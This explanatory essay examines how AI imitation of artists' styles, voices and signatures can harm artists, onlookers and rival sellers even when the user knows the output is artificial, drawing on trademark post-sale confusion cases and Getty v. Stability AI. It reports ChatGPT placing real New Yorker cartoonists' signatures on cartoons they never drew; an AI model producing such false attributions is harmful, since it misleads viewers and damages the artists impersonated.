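# AI imitation that harms third parties when the user knows it is artificial

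## The user, the onlooker and the person imitated

Generative AI systems can draw in a living artist's style, sing in a particular singer's voice and chat the way a real person does. The user who asks for the imitation often knows it is artificial, but it can still harm the artist whose style was copied, a stranger who later sees the picture and is misled, or someone in the same trade who loses a customer. Trademark law, which protects the names and signs that businesses sell under, has dealt with a similar situation for decades, because many buyers of fake and lookalike goods know what they are buying. Lawyers still disagree about whether such sales wrong anyone.

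Suppose an illustrator has drawn caricatures for twenty years in a style her readers recognise at a glance. A man who likes her work uses an image tool that carries a plain notice that everything it produces is AI-generated, and he has read the notice. He asks for a caricature of his town's mayor in her style and posts the result to a local forum without comment. People on the forum think she drew it. Some admire it, but one or two think her drawing has got worse, and an editor who had always thought of her as expensive and hard to get supposes that she now draws for anybody. If a disclosure rule (a legal duty to say that a piece of content or an interlocutor is artificial) required the notice in the tool, the toolmaker has complied with it, even though people on the forum don't know the picture is AI-generated.

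The man is the *direct user*: he prompts the system and knows that its output is artificial. The people on the forum are *onlookers*, who come across the output later and had no part in producing it. The illustrator is the *person imitated*, a term that also covers a studio or firm whose name, voice, face or mark somebody copies. The *rival seller* is easy to overlook. He might be another caricaturist across town, whom the man would have paid to draw the mayor if the tool had not existed. Nobody copied him or mistook anything for his work, but he loses the job. One person can fill two of these roles, since the illustrator is in the trade too and may lose a commission to the tool that copied her.

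Losses like the rival seller's seem to be common. Ocula's *Generative AI Has Taken Work From Almost Half of UK Illustrators* (2026) covers an Association of Illustrators survey in which almost half of UK illustrators had lost work to generative AI. The figure includes both artists whose style a tool had copied and artists whose clients simply stopped hiring them, so it cannot show how much of the lost work is due to imitation.

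Mistakes like the forum's have happened. In 2022 Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter based in Poland, learned that his name had been used in image prompts more than 93,000 times and that people were starting to mistake the results for his own paintings, according to Artnet News' *A.I. Is Exploding the Illustration World*. One image generator, Disco Diffusion, suggested his name as a prompt.

### Style mimicry and impersonation

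The man asked for *style mimicry*, which means new work in the recognisable style of an artist, writer or studio, without copying any particular work. Researchers who build technical defences against it use the term in nearly the same way. *StyleProtect* (2025) describes it as the ability of diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, to replicate an artist's visual style by learning from reference artworks. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) distinguishes it from copying an existing picture and likens it to re-rendering, in which, roughly, the prompt supplies the subject and the model draws it with the artist's look.

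*Impersonation* is output that presents itself as a particular person, by name, face, voice or way of speaking. A chatbot that answers as a named singer impersonates her. A new song that resembles her second album without using her name or voice is style mimicry. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) makes a similar distinction by motive, between imitating an artist's style to take its commercial value and misrepresenting the artist's identity to spread rumours and harmful content. But motive is an unreliable guide, because a picture can do both without anyone planning it.

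Knowles (2025), in *Wheaton illustrator says AI ripped off his unique style*, reports a case that combined style mimicry with impersonation. A fan sent Jason Seiler, an illustrator in Wheaton, Illinois, a caricature and told him that an AI app had made it. The drawing mimicked Seiler's style, although he had never drawn that person, and the signature "Jason Seiler" impersonated him. Seiler complained that the picture was insulting and that it threatened his living. Neither complaint depends on anyone having been deceived. The fan knew that an AI app had made the picture, and Knowles reports no viewer who didn't.

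In October 2026 Andrew Deck, a reporter for Nieman Lab, documented the same thing on a larger scale. ChatGPT had put the signatures of more than 15 *New Yorker* cartoonists, past and present, on cartoons that they never drew. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quotes the report at length. May's *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (2026) reproduces one of the cartoons, which shows Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds, with Brendan Loper's "BLOPER" in the corner. Loper told Deck that his signature is a "certificate of authenticity", which he puts only on work that he wants people to recognise as his. Deck explains that signatures matter so much now because people regularly strip cartoons from their original setting and share them online, where the signature may be the only thing left that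 ties a drawing to whoever drew it. An onlooker who checks the signature on one of these fakes will be misled about who drew it.

The user's responsibility depends partly on who adds the signature. According to PC Gamer's *Popular fantasy artist claims AI has ripped him off more than Picasso*, some of Rutkowski's imitators made pictures in his style and signed them with his name, so they can hardly claim innocence. In the case of the *New Yorker* cartoons that Landymore (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Caught Putting Signatures of Real Cartoonists on AI-Generated Comics*, ChatGPT added the names, and a user could post one without noticing the signature.

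The caricature of the mayor is the harder case because it is unsigned. A forged signature is a false statement about who drew the picture, and few people would defend it, but the unsigned caricature contains no false statement. The people on the forum wrongly conclude that the illustrator drew it because they know her work and see her style in the picture, an inference that would have been reasonable until recently.

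### What a trademark is for

Copyright law fits her situation badly. Joshua Sarnoff, an intellectual property expert at DePaul University, told Knowles that a copyright claim always depends on an earlier work that the new one is supposed to resemble, and in Seiler's case there was none. Asked whether a style by itself can have copyright, he answered "maybe, maybe not". He also pointed out that an artist would have to find out who prompted a picture before suing that person. Trademark law does not require an earlier work. It protects the link between a sign and its source, and that link failed on the forum.

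A trademark lets customers recognise a seller's goods or services and distinguish them from those of competitors, according to *Likelihood of confusion*, a guide from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *Rethinking Post-Sale Confusion* (Raustiala and Sprigman, 2018) sets out the usual economic account of why the law should protect trademarks, which has two parts. First, trademarks save buyers time. Someone who liked a bar of Dove soap can find another by looking for the name, without trying every soap on the shelf. Economists call the effort she saves a search cost. Second, trademarks give sellers a reason to keep their goods good, because buyers can find the soap again if they liked it and avoid it if they didn't. If any manufacturer could print "Dove" on any soap, the name would no longer guide buyers, and the original maker might spend less on quality because it would no longer collect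 the full return.

An illustrator's style can work partly like a trademark. An editor who recognises it knows roughly what a commission will bring, and the illustrator has good reason not to release sloppy drawings. Loper said of his signature, "It really is a brand." The comparison holds if people read the style as a sign of where a picture came from, whether or not a court would accept it as a trademark.

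The central test in trademark law is *likelihood of confusion*, meaning whether consumers are likely to believe mistakenly that two sellers' goods come from the same source. The USPTO finds it when the marks are confusingly similar and the goods are related. Marks can be similar in sound, appearance, meaning or general impression, so "T. Markey" conflicts with "Tee Marquee" despite the different spelling. The goods must also be related, and different owners have registered Dove for soap and Dove for ice cream bars because few shoppers would think one company makes both. Likelihood of confusion is the most common reason for refusing registration. In infringement suits, according to Raustiala and Sprigman, courts have generally treated it as enough for liability, without separate proof that it hurt anyone.

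That shortcut makes sense for buyers, the people the law had in mind. *Point-of-sale confusion* is a buyer's mistake, at the time of purchase, about who made or approved a product. Raustiala and Sprigman give the example of a shopper who buys a cheap lookalike thinking it is a pair of adidas shoes. Adidas may have lost a sale, or may lose later ones if the shoes disappoint her, and she has a pair that she may not have wanted had she known who made them. Since these mistakes are made while buying something, a court can presume harm once it has found confusion. Raustiala and Sprigman think the presumption is weaker where the buyer is wrong only about sponsorship, that is, about whether a company approved a product that somebody else made. AI imitation could easily produce this mistake. *The New Yorker* signed a contract with OpenAI in 2024, and a reader who had heard of it might suppose that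 the cartoonists had agreed to the signatures.

In *Marks, morals, and markets*, the legal scholar Jeremy Sheff argues for a contractualist theory of trademark as an alternative to the economic account. Under this theory, the test is whether a seller could justify their conduct to the people it affects. Sheff holds that the theory justifies the core of trademark law at least as convincingly as an appeal to consequences does. Like the economists, he starts with a producer who confuses consumers about the origin of goods, and both accounts center on a customer with a false belief.

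### The puzzle

If imitation is wrong because it deceives, and deception wrongs the person deceived, then an imitation that its user knows is artificial would seem to wrong nobody. The man who asked for the caricature got what he asked for and knew what it was. By this reasoning, the illustrator may dislike the result, as she may dislike a bad review, but she has no legal or moral grounds for complaint.

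The argument would equally excuse the seller of a fake luxury watch. A man buys one from a street stall for a few dollars, so he knows it is fake. Powell (2012), in *We All Know It's a Knock-off!*, cites research suggesting that consumers are eager to buy inauthentic goods to gain status without paying for it. The man wears the watch to dinner, where another guest takes it for the real thing. The buyer is the direct user, the guest is the onlooker, the watchmaker whose name is on the dial is the one imitated, and an honest maker of cheap watches, who might have had the sale, is the rival seller.

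In a 1987 case about counterfeit luxury watches, a US appeals court explained how such a sale could do harm even if it defrauded no buyer. Some people who would otherwise have bought the genuine watch buy the fake. The maker then earns less from its investment in quality and invests less, so future buyers find worse watches. Raustiala and Sprigman reply that this argument depends on the lost sales, for which the court offered no evidence. They point to a 2009 doctoral thesis at Harvard Business School in which over 40 percent of the counterfeit-handbag consumers studied eventually bought the authentic brand. For those buyers, the fake had only delayed a sale. The thesis studied handbags rather than watches, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the rest would have bought the real bag if there had been no fake, but it does show that the loss can't be assumed. The same doubt applies to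 the illustrator, because a man who wants a joke picture of the mayor for a forum would probably never have paid her for one.

The argument from deception can fail in two ways. It infers "nobody is deceived" from "the user knows", but people other than the user are deceived in the dinner table and forum cases. It also relies on the assumption that an imitation can do wrong only by deceiving. In what Raustiala and Sprigman call "harm without confusion", lookalikes become so common that people who want something distinctive stop buying the original, even though they all know who made what. Similarly, an illustrator may lose a commission because an editor mistakenly thinks she now draws for anybody, but she may also lose it because an editor who knows the pictures are AI-made has grown tired of seeing her style everywhere.

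Trademark law has two theories of confusion that do not require the buyer to be confused at the time of purchase. Under *post-sale confusion*, a trademark owner can complain that people who later see the product, such as the buyer's dinner guests, are mistaken about its origin, even if the buyer knew what it was. Under *initial-interest confusion*, the owner can complain that a mistake attracted a customer, even if the customer learned the truth before paying.

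Initial-interest and post-sale confusion are both contested. *Likelihood of Confusion* (2012) summarises the objections of Michael Grynberg, a law professor who thinks that extending liability beyond the point of purchase to these situations creates product monopolies and threatens free speech. In *Veblen Brands*, Sheff would discard post-sale confusion altogether, noting that the lower federal courts created it and that the Supreme Court has never considered it. Zhao, in *Morals in Place of Markets*, asks what harm a passer-by's mistake about a product does. Raustiala and Sprigman would keep the post-sale theory, but they think such confusion is "real, but rare" and want a brand owner who relies on it to prove the harm as well as the mistake.

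## Post-sale confusion in trademark law

American judges were already worried about the dinner guest in a 1955 case about a clock. The Atmos was a Swiss clock wound by slight changes in air temperature. From 1937 it had a single distinctive design, an open dial in a glass case framed in brass, and by the early 1950s it cost $175. In 1952 Mastercrafters, an American company, launched an electric clock that looked almost exactly like the Atmos and sold for $30 or $40. Vacheron, which imported the Atmos, sued several distributors of the copy, and Mastercrafters asked a federal court to declare that it was not competing unfairly.

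In *Mastercrafters C. & R. Co. v. Vacheron & Constantin, Etc*, the trial judge, McGohey (1954), ruled for Mastercrafters. Its copy of the Atmos clock had an electric cord, the words "Made in U. S. A." and the name "Mastercrafters" on the dial, about where an Atmos had "Le Coultre" or "Cartier". McGohey thought it "beyond imagining" that a customer who wanted a perpetual motion clock would buy this one by mistake. Three customers had asked about "the lower priced Atmos", but he took them for people who liked the design and did not think Vacheron had lost their business through deception.

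In *Mastercrafters Clock & Radio Co. v. Vacheron & Constantin-Le Coultre Watches* (1955), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed that decision. Judge Frank, writing for the court, agreed that a customer would notice the cord. But he reasoned that some customers would buy the cheap clock for the prestige of displaying it, and that visitors to their homes would probably take it for an Atmos without noticing the cord or the name. He held that this likelihood was enough to make Mastercrafters liable.

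Because Mastercrafters had copied the design on purpose, Frank required it to prove that confusion was unlikely. It had not done so, and Vacheron did not have to produce a confused visitor. The best evidence that anyone recognised the design came from a survey in which Vacheron showed 249 dealers a photograph of an Atmos with the name removed, and 210 of them named Le Coultre. Dealers know clocks, though, and Raustiala and Sprigman complain that the court hardly considered whether the general public would recognise the Atmos. In a footnote to his sentence about the visitor, Frank wrote that he thought this body of law needed changing in several respects, but that his views would have no significance unless the Supreme Court accepted them.

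### From clocks to cars

Vacheron's claim was for unfair competition. At that time the Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, covered only marks likely to confuse "purchasers". Congress struck out that word in 1962, and a House committee explained that the provision applied to potential purchasers as well as actual ones. *The Post-Sale Confusion Doctrine* (McCarthy, 1999) describes how the courts then split. Some began to count confusion among the general public, some counted only confusion among buyers and potential buyers, and a few still counted only confusion at the time of purchase.

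McCarthy sides with the courts that count anyone's confusion. She argues that trademark law aims both to spare the public confusion and to protect *goodwill*, the value to a seller of the public's favourable associations with its name or mark. A seller can lose goodwill through the mistaken opinion of someone who was not shopping. Raustiala and Sprigman read the committee's explanation more narrowly, and think a mistake should count only if it could affect someone's purchase, now or later. Mark McKenna, another trademark scholar, proposes a stricter test, under which the mistake must lead people to buy the defendant's goods. Since the buyer in a post-sale case knows what he is buying, McKenna's test would end the doctrine.

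Most courts accepted the theory. The Second Circuit applied it to jeans in *Lois Sportswear v. Levi Strauss* (1986), and the Sixth Circuit applied it to cars in *Ferrari v. Roberts* (1991), where the defendant sold Ferrari replicas. The *Ferrari* majority quoted a California trial court, which had reasoned that a rare car stops being unique once hundreds of replicas are on the road. The trial court added that even if a person who sees a replica "is not confused", Ferrari's exclusive association with the design has been "diluted and eroded".

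One judge dissented, objecting that the majority had misapplied the test for confusion and was reading "an anti-dilution provision" into the statute. *Dilution* is the weakening of a famous mark's distinctiveness or reputation, and the mark's owner can sue for it without showing that anybody was confused. Congress did not create a federal dilution claim until 1996, five years after *Ferrari*. A post on the law blog Written Description likewise says that a trademark owner has at most a dilution claim if nobody is confused, either at the sale or afterwards. The dissenter seems to have been right, because the court in *Mastercrafters* supposed that the visitor would make a mistake, whereas the passage borrowed in *Ferrari* would protect the carmaker from onlookers who make none.

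### Sheff's three kinds

Sheff argues that courts use the phrase "post-sale confusion" for three different kinds of liability.

In *bystander confusion*, an onlooker mistakes the copy for the original and so thinks worse of the original. The standard example is a 1986 case in Florida, *Rolex Watch U.S.A. v. Canner*. The court reasoned that people who examined counterfeit watches and believed they were real might be "unimpressed with the quality" and decide not to buy a Rolex.

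In *downstream confusion*, the buyer knows the product is fake but passes it on to somebody who doesn't. The man with the street-stall watch might sell it to a colleague as genuine or leave it to a nephew who never learns that it is fake.

*Status confusion* occurs when copies make the original seem less exclusive. In *Hermès v. Lederer* (2000), a dispute about lookalike handbags, the Second Circuit was troubled by buyers "achieving the status of owning the genuine article at a knockoff price".

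Sheff thinks downstream confusion conflicts with Supreme Court precedent on the first sale doctrine, which generally lets people resell genuine goods without the trademark owner's permission, and on contributory infringement, which limits when a seller is liable for what customers do later. He argues that status confusion doesn't belong in trademark law. Trademarks are usually justified on economic grounds because they give people information about products, but a handbag that signals wealth gives information about the person carrying it. Sheff considers it a First Amendment problem for a court to protect that signal, because the court is then taking sides in a social conversation.

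He accepts bystander confusion in theory. His complaint is that courts impose liability for it on speculation, because a sighting costs the original maker a sale only if five things happen:

1. A seller supplies a lookalike to a buyer who knows what it is.
2. The buyer uses it where a potential customer of the original maker can see it.
3. That potential customer takes it for the original.
4. He finds fault with it, and wrongly blames the original maker's goods.
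5. He therefore does not buy the original, and perhaps tells other people not to.

Courts usually ask only about the third step, and, as Written Description points out, the share of people confused can be small. In a 1988 case between Quality Inns and McDonald's, a court called 16.3 percent an appreciable number. This is reasonable when the people surveyed are shoppers, since one in six of them may be about to buy the wrong thing. But if a survey found that 16 percent of drivers who pass a replica Ferrari believe it is real, it would not show whether they thought the car looked slow and badly made, or whether any of them had planned to buy a Ferrari. Sheff would therefore make the plaintiff prove that its customers are likely to see the copies in use, and that those customers rely on what they see other people using rather than on advertisements or reviews.

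### adidas v. Payless

In 2001 adidas sued Payless ShoeSource, an American chain of discount shoe shops, over athletic shoes that resembled its own. One copied the look of the Superstar, an adidas basketball shoe with a ribbed rubber toe, but had four stripes instead of three. The heel, ankle cushion and rear tab also differed slightly, and the word "adidas" appeared nowhere on the shoe. Payless did not sell adidas, Nike or Puma. Its athletic shoes came from cheaper brands such as Airwalk and SafeTStep, so its customers had good reason to know they were not buying adidas.

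The company acknowledged that there was no likelihood of confusion at the cash register, and based its case partly on confusion among people who would later see customers wearing the shoes. Before the trial, the federal district court in Oregon held that the company's failure to allege point-of-sale confusion was "of no consequence", because courts had already accepted both post-sale and initial-interest confusion.

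The jury found that Payless had infringed wilfully and awarded more than $300 million, made up of $30.6 million for actual damages, $137 million for Payless's profits and another $137 million as punishment. Only about a tenth of the award compensated for loss. The court later cut the total to $65 million, still more than twice the jury's figure for actual damages.

Raustiala and Sprigman open their critique of the doctrine with this case. Their first objection is that few people notice. They imagine somebody walking past thousands of people on a New York street in the Payless shoes. Suppose that a tenth of these people own adidas shoes, that a tenth of those owners are thinking of buying another pair soon, and that a further 5 percent of the crowd are considering their first pair. Then 6 percent of the crowd are potential customers. Most of them will never look at the shoes, and most who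 do will not register what they saw. Raustiala and Sprigman think this leaves a handful of people at most.

The percentages are invented and describe one pair of shoes on one walk. Raustiala and Sprigman acknowledge that a plaintiff could multiply them by the number of pairs sold and the number of days people wore them. For a national chain, the total might be large even if hardly anybody notices a given pair. They respond that the trademark owner should produce evidence of the total and that a court should not assume it.

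Their second objection concerns who could be confused. She must know adidas well enough for the shoes to remind her of it, but not so well that she notices the extra stripe. She must be near enough to see the resemblance but too far away, or too distracted, to see the differences. If the alleged harm is to adidas's reputation for quality, she must also notice that the shoes are badly made, but a person who can see loose stitching can probably also see the fourth stripe. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, made a similar point in May 2018 in *adidas v. Skechers*. It reasoned that consumers who had trouble telling the two companies' shoes apart would probably not be able to see a difference in quality either, and it found no evidence that they would come to associate lesser quality with adidas.

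This argument is strong for lookalikes but much weaker for counterfeits, which Raustiala and Sprigman leave for another article. A dinner guest can hold a fake Rolex, see that it is poorly finished and still believe that Rolex made it, because the name is on the dial. Jason Seiler's name on the caricature sent to him could mislead people in the same way, and anyone who thought the drawing was bad would have had reason to blame him.

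The argument is also weaker when the buyer knew the product was a copy only because of where he bought it. Raustiala and Sprigman recognise this exception in a footnote. Sometimes the shop makes the origin obvious but nothing about the goods themselves does, and onlookers never saw the shop.

Their third objection is that confusion can help the company being copied. A woman sees several strangers wearing copies of Converse Chuck Taylors, takes them for real ones, concludes that the style is back in fashion, and buys a real pair. Raustiala and Sprigman call this the advertising effect, and they cite a study of 31 shoe brands by the economist Yi Qian, who found that counterfeits increased sales of high-end shoes. But if the shoes are already popular, the copies may persuade fashion-conscious people that everyone has them, and the trend ends sooner. The copier may have helped both to start the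 trend and to end it, so it can be very hard to tell whether Converse has gained or lost. In such cases, Raustiala and Sprigman would generally have courts order the copying to stop but not award money.

### Whether the mistake matters to anybody

Raustiala and Sprigman's demand for proof of harm is part of a wider campaign to bring *materiality* into trademark law. Materiality requires that a mistake be likely to affect what people choose, and US courts already apply this requirement to false advertising. If Rolex falsely advertised its watches as water resistant, a competitor who sued would normally have to show that buyers care about water resistance. But Rolex can sue a street trader for selling fakes without showing that anybody cares who made the watch.

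Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor, argues that trademark law once did not need a separate materiality requirement. Infringement used to mean putting a nearly identical mark on competing goods at a similar price, so a mistake obviously mattered to the buyer. Courts now also grant injunctions over supposed sponsorship, or some distant relationship between two companies, without evidence that consumers "care one whit". McKenna and Mark Lemley give the extreme example of soccer fans who had to take off their trousers at a World Cup match because the team's colours might have misled people about sponsorship. In *Irrelevant Confusion* (2010), they proposed a materiality test for claims about sponsorship or affiliation. Elsewhere they go further, suggesting that every trademark plaintiff should have to show that the defendant is likely to confuse consumers about something material to them.

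Such a test would be fairly easy to apply at the point of sale, where one can ask whether the mistake influenced the purchase. After the sale, the people who are confused may not be buying anything. Written Description lists some of the things a trademark owner might then have to prove: that onlookers care about the brand, that they noticed defects, that they thought the product had become too common, or that they might realistically have bought the original if they had not seen the copy. The post calls this "a nearly impossible evidentiary burden".

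It also suggests a possible solution. In false advertising cases, some courts presume that a literally false statement is material, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000). The word "Rolex" on a fake watch is literally false, so a court could presume that it matters and require the trader to show otherwise. The same presumption could apply to a forged signature on a cartoon. It would not apply to the unsigned caricature, so the illustrator would have to prove that it mattered to someone that she had not drawn it.

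A milder suggestion in the same post is to keep the test for infringement but restrict the remedy. US courts already do this when two businesses with the same name operate far apart. In *Dawn Donut* (1959), the Second Circuit refused to stop a company from selling doughnuts under another firm's mark because the mark's owner did no retail business in the area, but the owner could return to court if it planned to expand there. A court could likewise find that lookalikes infringe, but refuse an injunction until the trademark owner showed that onlookers would probably see them and be misled.

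### Iconix v. Dream Pairs

In June 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that post-sale confusion can count even if it does not affect a later purchase. The case involved Iconix, which owns the sportswear brand Umbro, whose flattened diamond has been on football boots in Britain since 1987. Dream Pairs sold shoes through Amazon with a logo that the trial judge described as a tilted, broken square with a shape like a P in the middle. He found that the resemblance to the Umbro diamond was very faint and that nobody was likely to be confused, either when buying the shoes or afterwards. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024, reasoning that people usually see a boot on somebody's foot from above, and that the square looks flatter and much more like the diamond from that angle.

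Dream Pairs then made an argument close to Raustiala and Sprigman's. It accepted that post-sale confusion can be relevant, but argued that such confusion should be actionable only if it influences people when they later buy or choose goods. Briggs and Stephens (2025), in *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL v Dream Pairs Europe Inc and another*, rejected this. They pointed out that the statute refers to confusion "on the part of the public", and that neither it nor the international agreement behind it mentions the point of purchase. The statute's list of infringing uses includes advertising and putting a sign on packaging, both of which can happen long before a purchase. The judges thought it unsustainable that a misleading advertisement would be lawful unless somebody was still confused when paying.

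They also relied on an earlier case, in which a trader named Reed sold unofficial Arsenal scarves and souvenirs from a stall near the football club's ground, with a sign telling customers that the goods were not official. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice held that the sign did not protect him, because people who came across the goods away from the stall might think they came from the club. The man who ordered the mayor's caricature had also read a notice, but his audience on the forum was in the same position as people who see one of Reed's scarves on the street.

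Iconix still lost. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge had considered how the logo looked from different angles and had reached a view that a reasonable judge could hold, so the Court of Appeal should not have replaced it with its own. The justices added that the logo was also on the top of the boot, where a person looking down would see it square-on. Briggs and Stephens acknowledged that neither legal question decided the appeal, so a later court might treat their answers as strong guidance rather than binding precedent. But the answers were unanimous, and the justices gave them because the court had taken the case to settle those questions.

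The British rule protects trademark owners less than it seems to. A significant proportion of the relevant public must be likely to be confused, which judges assess by imagining a reasonably observant "average consumer". They assume he pays as much attention to goods he sees in the street as to goods he is thinking of buying, though real pedestrians do not. This assumption comes from a case in which Picasso's heirs tried to stop a carmaker from registering the name "Picaro". People are careful when they buy cars, and the EU courts refused to assume that people who merely see one pay less attention. Infringement also requires somebody to use the sign in the course of trade. The company that sold the image tool was trading, but the man who used it to post the caricature for fun was not.

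In reply to the demand for proof of harm, the judges mainly argue that a trademark's essential function is to guarantee origin, and that damage to that function "is complete if an average consumer is confused about the origin of goods". The owner doesn't have to prove lost sales, though they may follow. The judges quote an earlier judgment by Lord Justice Arnold, who observed that some marks have never been of much use at the moment of sale. A diner cannot see the mark on a wine cork until someone opens the bottle, and few people turn over a pot to find the potter's mark before they buy it. These marks are mostly for people who encounter the goods later, for instance at a friend's table, and might want the same.

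Raustiala and Sprigman could answer that a guarantee of origin is valuable only because people rely on it when deciding what to buy, so a mistake that nobody acts on does no harm. This seems right for a single passer-by, but it is harder to maintain when mistakes become common, because the mark then becomes a poor guide for everybody, including people who do want to buy. This leaves the owner and its customers worse off, even if no particular mistake cost the owner a sale.

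Some lost sales are also impossible to trace. A customer who decides not to buy something seldom explains why, and may not remember the bad impression that put him off. Raustiala and Sprigman themselves describe how a person who could never afford a Ferrari might photograph a shabby replica, post it with a rude comment and put off somebody who could. They would allow a claim on such facts if the trademark owner showed that onlookers were likely to pass on their opinions to buyers. The illustrator will probably never hear from the editor who saw the caricature on the forum and decided not to call her. If the law required her to identify him, it would rarely protect her. Under Sheff's burden of proof, she would instead have to show that editors look at forums like that one and choose illustrators partly by what they see there, and she might be able to find evidence of that.

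## AI outputs that reach people who did not make them

In trademark terms, AI output tends to produce bystander confusion and downstream confusion together. A dinner guest can mistake a fake watch for a real one, but the wearer keeps the watch. When the man posted the caricature of the mayor, everyone on the forum could view, save and share it. A viewer who takes the caricature for the illustrator's work may think worse of her (bystander confusion), and may also pass it on as hers to somebody who has no reason to doubt it (downstream confusion).

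### Getty Images v. Stability AI

In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales had to decide whether people like these count. Getty Images licenses photographs to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. Each picture on its websites has a translucent grey banner across it with the name "Getty Images" or, on a sister site, "iStock", and customers must pay for a licence to get a copy without this watermark. Stability AI, a British company, offered an image generator called Stable Diffusion. Its training pictures included some of Getty's watermarked ones, so it sometimes put the watermarks on the pictures it generated.

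Getty dropped its main copyright claims before the trial ended. It had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and Stability had blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples of copied pictures. That left a narrower copyright claim about importing the model into Britain, a trademark claim about the watermarks, and a claim for *passing off*, the older English action against traders who misrepresent their goods as someone else's.

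The trademark claim depended on how an average consumer would understand the watermark, so the two sides had to settle who the consumers were. They agreed on three groups of direct users: people who downloaded the model and ran it on their own computers, people who sent it requests from their own software, and people who typed prompts into Stability's website, DreamStudio. Getty also wanted to include members of the public who had only seen a picture that a friend or colleague showed them.

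The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, did not accept this argument. Getty had left it out of its written claim, which is supposed to tell the defendant what case it has to meet, and had given it one line in its opening argument. She also thought the evidence pointed the other way. She accepted that users often share the pictures they make, and that at work they may make them only to share. But people want to share pictures that "look good", and a stray watermark spoils a picture. Users on Reddit called the watermarks "quite annoying" and swapped advice on removing them. The few who posted watermarked pictures did so to point out the watermarks, mostly to people who already knew what caused them. Getty itself had argued that users would probably throw such pictures away, which did not fit well with its claim that they were showing them to their friends.

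Both sides accepted the Supreme Court's ruling in *Iconix* that confusion after a sale can count, and Smith did not reject that principle. She noted that a court often needs no evidence of such confusion, for example when people see a product on a friend. She found only that Getty had not shown that outsiders realistically come across its watermark in this way. Another claimant could still succeed by pleading the point properly and proving that people share the pictures.

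Leaving the onlookers out also allowed notices to carry more weight. Smith held that a court should consider everything likely to be in a consumer's mind when he sees the sign, including what he read on the web pages from which he downloaded the model. That was reasonable because everyone she was considering had used one of those routes. She contrasted an earlier case about YouTube's short videos, in which the deputy judge, Michael Tappin, refused to count what users had seen on their way to the videos because some viewers would be looking at another person's screen with the videos already open. The people on the forum are in that position because they never saw the image tool, so on Tappin's approach a court would ignore the tool's notice when asking what they believed.

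Smith did find that Stability had infringed Getty's iStock marks through early versions of the model, and the Getty Images mark through version 2.1. The model produces a different picture each time, and many of its watermarks are too garbled to read, so she tied these findings to three example pictures and said it was impossible to know how many similar ones users had made. She dismissed the claim over two later versions because Getty could not show that any user in Britain had got a watermark from either.

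Smith thought the people likely to be mistaken were the direct users, who knew that the pictures were artificial. She found that many technically skilled users would assume Getty had licensed its photographs for the training, though they would not think it had supplied a picture. DreamStudio users might make the same assumption, or think that the picture came from Getty. A notice that a picture is AI-generated does not correct a mistake about who approved it. Smith's three examples therefore contradict the assumption, in the puzzle at the start of this subject, that a user who knows the output is artificial is not deceived at all.

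She also held Stability responsible for marks that no user had asked for. This might help the *New Yorker* cartoonists whose signatures ChatGPT copied, or at least any who had registered their signatures as trademarks in Britain. Their evidence would be better than Getty's in one respect. A signature makes a cartoon look finished, so a user has no reason to throw the cartoon away.

### Why the reputation claim failed

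British law also protects a well-known trademark against some kinds of harm that involve no confusion. A trademark owner can complain that another sign weakens the mark's distinctiveness, damages its reputation or takes unfair advantage of it. In each case the owner must show that the use has changed its customers' economic behaviour, or that there is a serious likelihood that it will. A judge can infer the change from the probabilities and normal practice in the trade, but not from supposition.

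Getty argued in writing that its customers would use Stable Diffusion to make pictures like Getty's without paying. Smith found no evidence of this and pointed out that the claim concerned only pictures with watermarks, so a customer trying to avoid the licence fee would get another unusable watermarked picture.

At the trial, Getty argued instead that a proliferation of watermarked AI pictures would weaken its marks, but Smith could not tell how many such pictures there were. Getty estimated that people had made 12.59 billion pictures with the various versions of Stable Diffusion by August 2023, and Stability held 243 million that DreamStudio users had made. Stability's lawyers had said that copying these would take 472 hours and storing them would be incredibly expensive. Getty decided not to ask for them, and it did not offer a statistical estimate either. Smith thought Getty had chosen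 not to use the available evidence, apparently because of the cost, and could not complain about the result.

Getty's best evidence of damage to its reputation was a set of pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus partly undressed, with Getty watermarks, which Getty had made itself in experiments for the case. Smith thought that if ordinary users had been getting pictures like these by accident, there would have been a barrage of complaints. She also agreed with Stability that somebody who sets out to make pornography would see a watermark on it as "an artefact associated with their own peccadillos" and not as a message from Getty. This is probably true of the person who typed the prompt, but not necessarily of somebody he sends the picture to, who didn't see the prompt and may know nothing about how the model works. Smith had already ruled that Getty could not rely on such recipients.

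Smith was more open to a claim about distorted news pictures that still looked like photographs. The model could produce them, and a Getty employee had testified that people who linked them to Getty would think less of its work. Smith accepted that Getty might have had a claim if real users had been getting such pictures. But Getty could not show how often this had happened, or that any customer had behaved differently because of it.

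The judge did not decide the passing-off claim, which would matter more to most illustrators because it does not require a registered trademark. Stability argued that passing off may not cover post-sale confusion, except where a buyer wants the goods in order to deceive somebody else and the seller deliberately profits from that. The exception resembles downstream confusion but is narrower. It would cover a dealer who supplies forgeries to a dishonest gallery, but not a toolmaker whose customer posts a caricature for fun without saying how he made it.

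In December 2025 Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the remaining copyright claim but refused Stability permission to appeal the trademark findings, which Popple and Acton (2026) call "limited and historic". She also refused Getty's application for a penal notice (a formal warning that breaking the order may be contempt of court) in connection with those findings, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, published shortly before the 2026 hearing, describes the appeal, which does not concern onlookers or watermarks, as an attempt to hold Stability liable for copyright infringement.

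### Pictures that people want to share

Getty's difficulty was that its watermark ruins the picture, whereas an artist's style is usually the reason somebody wants it. In 2023 Tomer Hanuka, an artist in New York, found 400 images in his style for sale under his name on a marketplace for NFTs, which are tradable digital certificates of ownership. Whoever made the images knew they were AI imitations and hoped buyers would not realize it. The legal scholar Katrina Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers*, quotes Hanuka's complaint that the trade "uses my identity in a way that I just can't control".

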